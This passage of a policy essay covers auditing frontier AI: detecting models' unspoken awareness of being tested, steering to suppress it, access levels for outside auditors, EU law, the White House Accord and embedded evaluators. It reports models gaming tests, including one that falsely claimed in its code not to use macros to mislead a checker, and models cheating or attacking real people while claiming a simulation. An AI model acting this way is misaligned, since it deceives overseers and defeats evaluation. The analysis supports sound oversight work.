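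To find unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic copied Mythos Preview's activations just before each reply and gave them to a second model it had trained to describe activations in words. A third model then judged whether the description mentioned a test. In one conversation, a simulated customer of an illegal marketplace tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. Mythos Preview refused. Its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the description of its activations mentioned a "safety evaluation context".

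As a check, the company applied the same method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. This suggests the method does not flag awareness indiscriminately, though ordinary programming looks much less like a test than a uranium deal does. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, and there is no known correct answer to show which of the two was right.

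The share of turns also understates the problem, because 28.7% of conversations showed some unspoken awareness. Yet in the kinds of scenario that most often made the model suspicious, such as a threatened shutdown, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved.

Reading the internals was also informative in a few cases from the model's training. In one, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output did not mention grading, but the description of its activations referred to the line as a trick to mislead a checker. Someone who saw only the program would have found the false line but could have taken it for a mistake. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thought about a grader caused the model to write the line.

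#### Recognition is becoming more common

Newer models more often detect that they are being tested, at least by some measures. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2 tries to include the effect on behaviour. One AI model examined each audit transcript with tools for reading internals, and another scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to something the audited model chose to do. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more. But this connection does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by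 how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about either.

The trend extends to Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals within a few months.

### Awareness can make behaviour better or worse

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But later experiments do not support a simple correction in one direction, such as assuming from the o3 result that models are always a little worse than they look in a test.

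One quick experiment does fit the pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and varied only one sentence, and peralice calls the results tentative. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so any auditor can repeat it on a larger scale.

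OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one.

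The models with the largest gaps also misidentified the test's purpose most often. This makes sense if, for example, a model mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence and continues past a warning it would heed in ordinary use. How a model interprets a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested would not measure that interpretation.

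The British hacking test shows that a model can attempt serious harm while apparently believing it is in a simulation. In that test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were not real, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so the stated belief may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

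Newer models behaved better in this kind of scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. An outsider who sees only the behaviour has little chance of telling which explanation is right.

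### Suppressing awareness alters the model

An auditor with internal access could try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. If nothing else changed, its behaviour would resemble what customers will see. Anthropic has tried this by steering an early version of Mythos Preview.

The company first wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that in one an agent recognised a test and in the other it did not. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction v, and the steering pushes the model's activations h the opposite way:

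v = average(h, test recognised) − average(h, test not recognised)

h_steered = h − αv

Two more directions came from prompts about monitoring and about behaving differently when unobserved. Anthropic set the strength α to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, because stronger steering began to cause garbled or strange replies. For comparison, it also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

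Suppressing the awareness directions reduced the model's remarks about being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Most clearly, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the steering, the model behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The irrelevant directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, so the disturbance alone does not explain the change.

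They cannot exclude another explanation, though. A model suspects a test when it notices something odd about a request, and it recognises harmful requests in the same way. Reducing that suspicion might make the model easier for real criminals to fool, as well as less aware of evaluators. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that strengthens this worry. Anthropic suppressed features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", which a model also needs to recognise in ordinary use. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

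Customers never use the steered model. An auditor cannot take its rate of misbehaviour as an estimate for the deployed model, because steering may have removed caution that would have survived deployment. Comparing results with and without steering is still useful. If steering clearly reduces awareness and behaviour hardly changes, the auditor has some reason to trust the ordinary test. If behaviour gets much worse, the ordinary test deserves less trust, though the true rate remains unknown. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same steering tools that a developer has used in its own tests. That seems a sensible minimum, because otherwise evaluators can neither check the developer's comparison nor try other steering directions.

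#### Making the test look like work

Another option is to change the test instead of the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that takes real conversations from a recent model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. Because the conversations are real, they contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test. The method requires no steering and is the closest counterpart to Azriel and Mendelson's idea of checking a chip during its ordinary work.

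Testing a model on customers' conversations is better at measuring common faults than at provoking rare ones, since few customers give a model a chance to sabotage its developer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. OpenAI also acknowledges that developers usually cannot share these conversations with outside auditors because they are private. An auditor with access to every activation in the model could still lack the ordinary prompts needed to find out how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

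## Who may use the access and who controls it

An auditor sees customers' conversations, like much else, only if the developer agrees. The developer normally picks its auditors, negotiates what they may examine, runs the machines, keeps the logs and can end the work. In chip security, more parties share these powers. A smart-card maker needs an accredited laboratory to examine its chip and a national authority to certify it. The owner of an OpenTitan chip can put it in a state that locks out even the manufacturer.

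Outsiders usually get only the access to AI models that they can negotiate, and this is still the case in the United States. The main exception is the European Union, where a regulator can demand access.

### How much access, and how much confidence

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that developers and evaluators could use to describe what they have agreed. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to do the work.

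| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw chains of thought, versions from different stages of training, versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the topics left out of the training data | At least 20 | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the safety filters' responses | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | A significant jump in ability |
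| AL3 | Also full activations, gradients and logits, and the safety filters themselves | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

A developer could grant everything listed for AL2, the grey-box level, without letting the auditor view activations. Charnock and colleagues count viewing activations as grey-box access in their general list of access methods, but their detailed table includes activations only at AL3.

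Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, though AL3 is more experimental. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Outside evaluators also had far too little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a week or less.

The parts of a level depend on each other. An evaluator who has only a week cannot make much use of comprehensive documentation, though log-probabilities can save some time. Information cannot fully replace access to the model, because even an evaluator with the entire training set would find it very hard to detect some hidden triggers by querying the model.

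*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Access to models | Length | Who audits | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus logits | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
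| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Months | Accredited organisations | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | White-box, for all models | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Also the hardware and tamper-evident logs | Continuous | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

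The paper describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at AAL-2 would use some access to internals to look for sandbagging, but they would get full white-box access only at AAL-3. The paper's guess is that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if developers and funders invest heavily.

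An auditor can have deep access and still provide little assurance. If a developer gave an auditor everything AL3 calls for, but only for one model and five weeks, the audit would still fall far short of AAL-3, which requires years of monitoring and the authority to examine any system or decision in the company. According to the paper, a developer runs many models and versions at once, so the auditor might find the public product well controlled and never learn about a riskier internal tool.

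### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can meet this duty, and two of its appendices concern access.

Appendix 3.4 covers the resources of evaluation teams. Apollo Research notes that adequate access for in-house evaluators includes chains of thought and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the appendix also treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations and covers information such as relevant training data and past results.

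Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, developers that have signed it should have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets, but they do not need accreditation.

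The Code leaves open to interpretation how deep outsiders' access must go. It distinguishes between best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels, which makes AL1 the minimum and puts white-box access beyond the current state of the art. They argue that black-box access before release appears to be best practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon provide it. On this reading, developers help to set their own minimum, and they don't have to give access to their models' internals as long as none of them does so.

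Apollo Research argues that black-box methods that were good enough for older models are no longer state of the art, because evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. In an article written with AVERI, Apollo asks governments to issue guidelines on what state-of-the-art access means under Appendix 3.5. Until an authority settles the question, a developer can defend black-box access by pointing out that its rivals offer the same.

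The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers that do not depend on the Code. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention activations, though a hook that reads them could reasonably count as a technical means.

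A developer that refuses this access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers, which began to apply in August 2026, come closest to letting someone other than the developer open the test port. But they are powers to investigate and do not give auditors in general a right to look inside a model.

### The demand for equal access

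Apollo Research and AVERI want outside evaluators in routine audits to get the functional equivalent of any access the developer's own evaluators used. The developer could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well.

Under this rule, nobody needs to list every technique in advance, because outsiders would automatically gain new ways to examine models as developers invent them. Technical difficulty also becomes a less convincing excuse for refusing access, since the developer has already built the tool.

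However, a developer could comply with an equal access rule by examining its own models less. If its staff never read a model's activations, outsiders would not get to read them either. Outsiders would also need to know what the staff had done, and the developer controls that information. Apollo Research and AVERI partly address these problems by asking separately for a minimum that includes fine-tuning, raw chains of thought and intermediate activations.

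A developer might also object that it can vet and monitor its employees, whereas an outside evaluator may soon work for its competitors. The rule can partly accommodate this concern because equivalent access need not be identical. For instance, an employee could use a hook directly while an auditor uses the same hook inside an enclave.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and calls on developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Evaluators would get the access available to senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments, including to tools those staff could have used but didn't. Because of the exception, auditors would still be unable to see customers' conversations.

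Many of these proposals come from people who would use the access. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the letter's signatories include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They know better than most what their work requires, but they also have an interest in expanding it.

### The White House Accord

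The main American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the Accord has four layers:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and in use.
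2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

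The companies agreed on deadlines in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for each company to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

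The auditor may therefore start a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for the controls under audit. The third layer also concerns the company's controls, not the model. An auditor could meet all its requirements by interviewing staff, checking records and testing the monitoring system, without seeing the model's activations. This work would be useful, but it would not show whether the model conceals an ability.

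Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it now reviews. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured it. The same is true of A-LIGN, the audit firm where Patrick Sullivan works. His Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asks for rules for auditors under the Accord and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Still, the gap that Desai and Sullivan describe is real, and developers can fill it as they like.

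Accreditation would help only if it covered the right skills. Desai distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls. Neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. Accounting credentials don't show whether someone can recognise a misleading probe, and a specialist in probes may be unable to tell whether a company follows its own release procedure.

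*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would oversee the programme. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Neither the programme nor the body existed when the paper appeared, so nobody could yet accredit the organisations required for the paper's near-term goal of AAL-2. A draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have let evaluators work without a licence.

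### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has worked inside both companies under different terms. In its August 2026 investigation at OpenAI, three researchers spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance. This arrangement is a reasonable way to get quick answers about a known incident but a poor way to discover unexpected problems, because investigators have no automatic right to pursue anything strange they find.

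Anthropic made a more open-ended offer in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They were to verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment and work in its offices.

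Anthropic's stated reason for this arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

METR's first published result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question about the company more than any one model. Outsiders could hardly have answered it by querying a model, so employee-like access was clearly valuable. But METR did not need to read activations to answer it, so the assessment is weak evidence about how well an audit of internals would work.

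Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture, a large consulting firm, announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so whether it counts as independent depends on how independence is defined.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's business without much harm. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets a stricter test, that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The same firm could pass the first test and fail the second. The second test seems better for an auditor, because a firm can be reluctant to upset a valued partner without depending on it.

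### What the evaluators may publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, while EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These reports seem to disagree about who has the final say, but the November assessment shows how both can be true.

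METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

In return, METR had negotiated permission to say whether Anthropic had used its right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

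Readers still cannot check the reasoning. This is a serious limitation here, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion, so it is harder to take a trusted evaluator's word than it would be if the evidence were clearer.

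The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The limit on reasons might not have changed much in November, because a method that speeds up AI research is valuable intellectual property, and publishing it could also increase the risks that the evaluators are there to reduce. The time limit would matter more, since a secret method may become common knowledge in a year, and readers could then examine the evidence.

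A company's board or a regulator could also check an evaluator's reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving full reports to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The letter calls for prompt and unfiltered communication between evaluators and the board, and the Accord's fourth layer gives a board committee a similar role. A board is better placed than the public to act on a secret finding, but it has a duty to the company. At AAL-3, *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore adds an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

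### A few trusted auditors or many independent ones

Anthropic's reasons for using evaluators support giving a small number of them very deep access. A small team can spend months learning how a company works, take a suspicion about a chart to the engineer who made it, and see secrets that the company would not show to fifty organisations. Suitable people are also scarce. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which makes experienced evaluators even harder to find.

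A team that works closely with a company can lose its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw, and also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

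Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's defenders could reply that its disclosures are more candid than most and that it published a report showing how much Anthropic had removed. Both points count in METR's favour, but they are evidence about the people now doing the work. The arrangement would be just as easy to revoke if their successors were less willing to criticise.

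The alternative is to let in more organisations. The open letter asks developers to embed several with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. A company would find it harder to win over five organisations than one, and each might notice something the others missed.

More auditors also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of leaking something serious and a 40% chance of finding a particular hidden fault. If these chances are independent, then for n auditors

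chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98^n

chance of finding the fault = 1 − 0.6^n

| Auditors | Chance of a leak | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% |
| 10 | 18% | 99% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the first few auditors a developer adds are likely to be the most worthwhile. Going from one auditor to three adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a leak and 38 to the chance of finding the fault. Going from three to ten adds another 12 points to the risk and 21 to the chance of finding the fault.

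The benefit also depends on the auditors failing independently. If all ten must use the same restricted interface, or answer the same questions agreed in advance, they will tend to miss the same things. The British sandbagging game suggests that ten auditors with black-box access may be less useful than two who can fine-tune the model.

Developers can reduce the risk of a leak without refusing auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing an audit so that different teams see different parts of the company, and keeping the most sensitive material on site. Enclaves would be particularly helpful for model internals, because an auditor who never holds the weights cannot leak them. If enclaves make adding an auditor much less risky, the argument for restricting internal access to a trusted few weakens. It remains strong for documents and conversations with staff, because an auditor has to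 understand these and will remember them.

A larger market risks letting developers shop for a lenient auditor, and the Accord does nothing to prevent this. An auditor who depends on one developer's fees has a reason to go easy on it, and adding more such auditors increases the competition to please developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company under audit would have to fund the audit.

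Independent funding matters most when a developer refuses access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent mediators settle access disputes quickly. If a company still refuses without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors already may. To do so, an auditor would need to be confident that it could survive losing that client, so the open letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.
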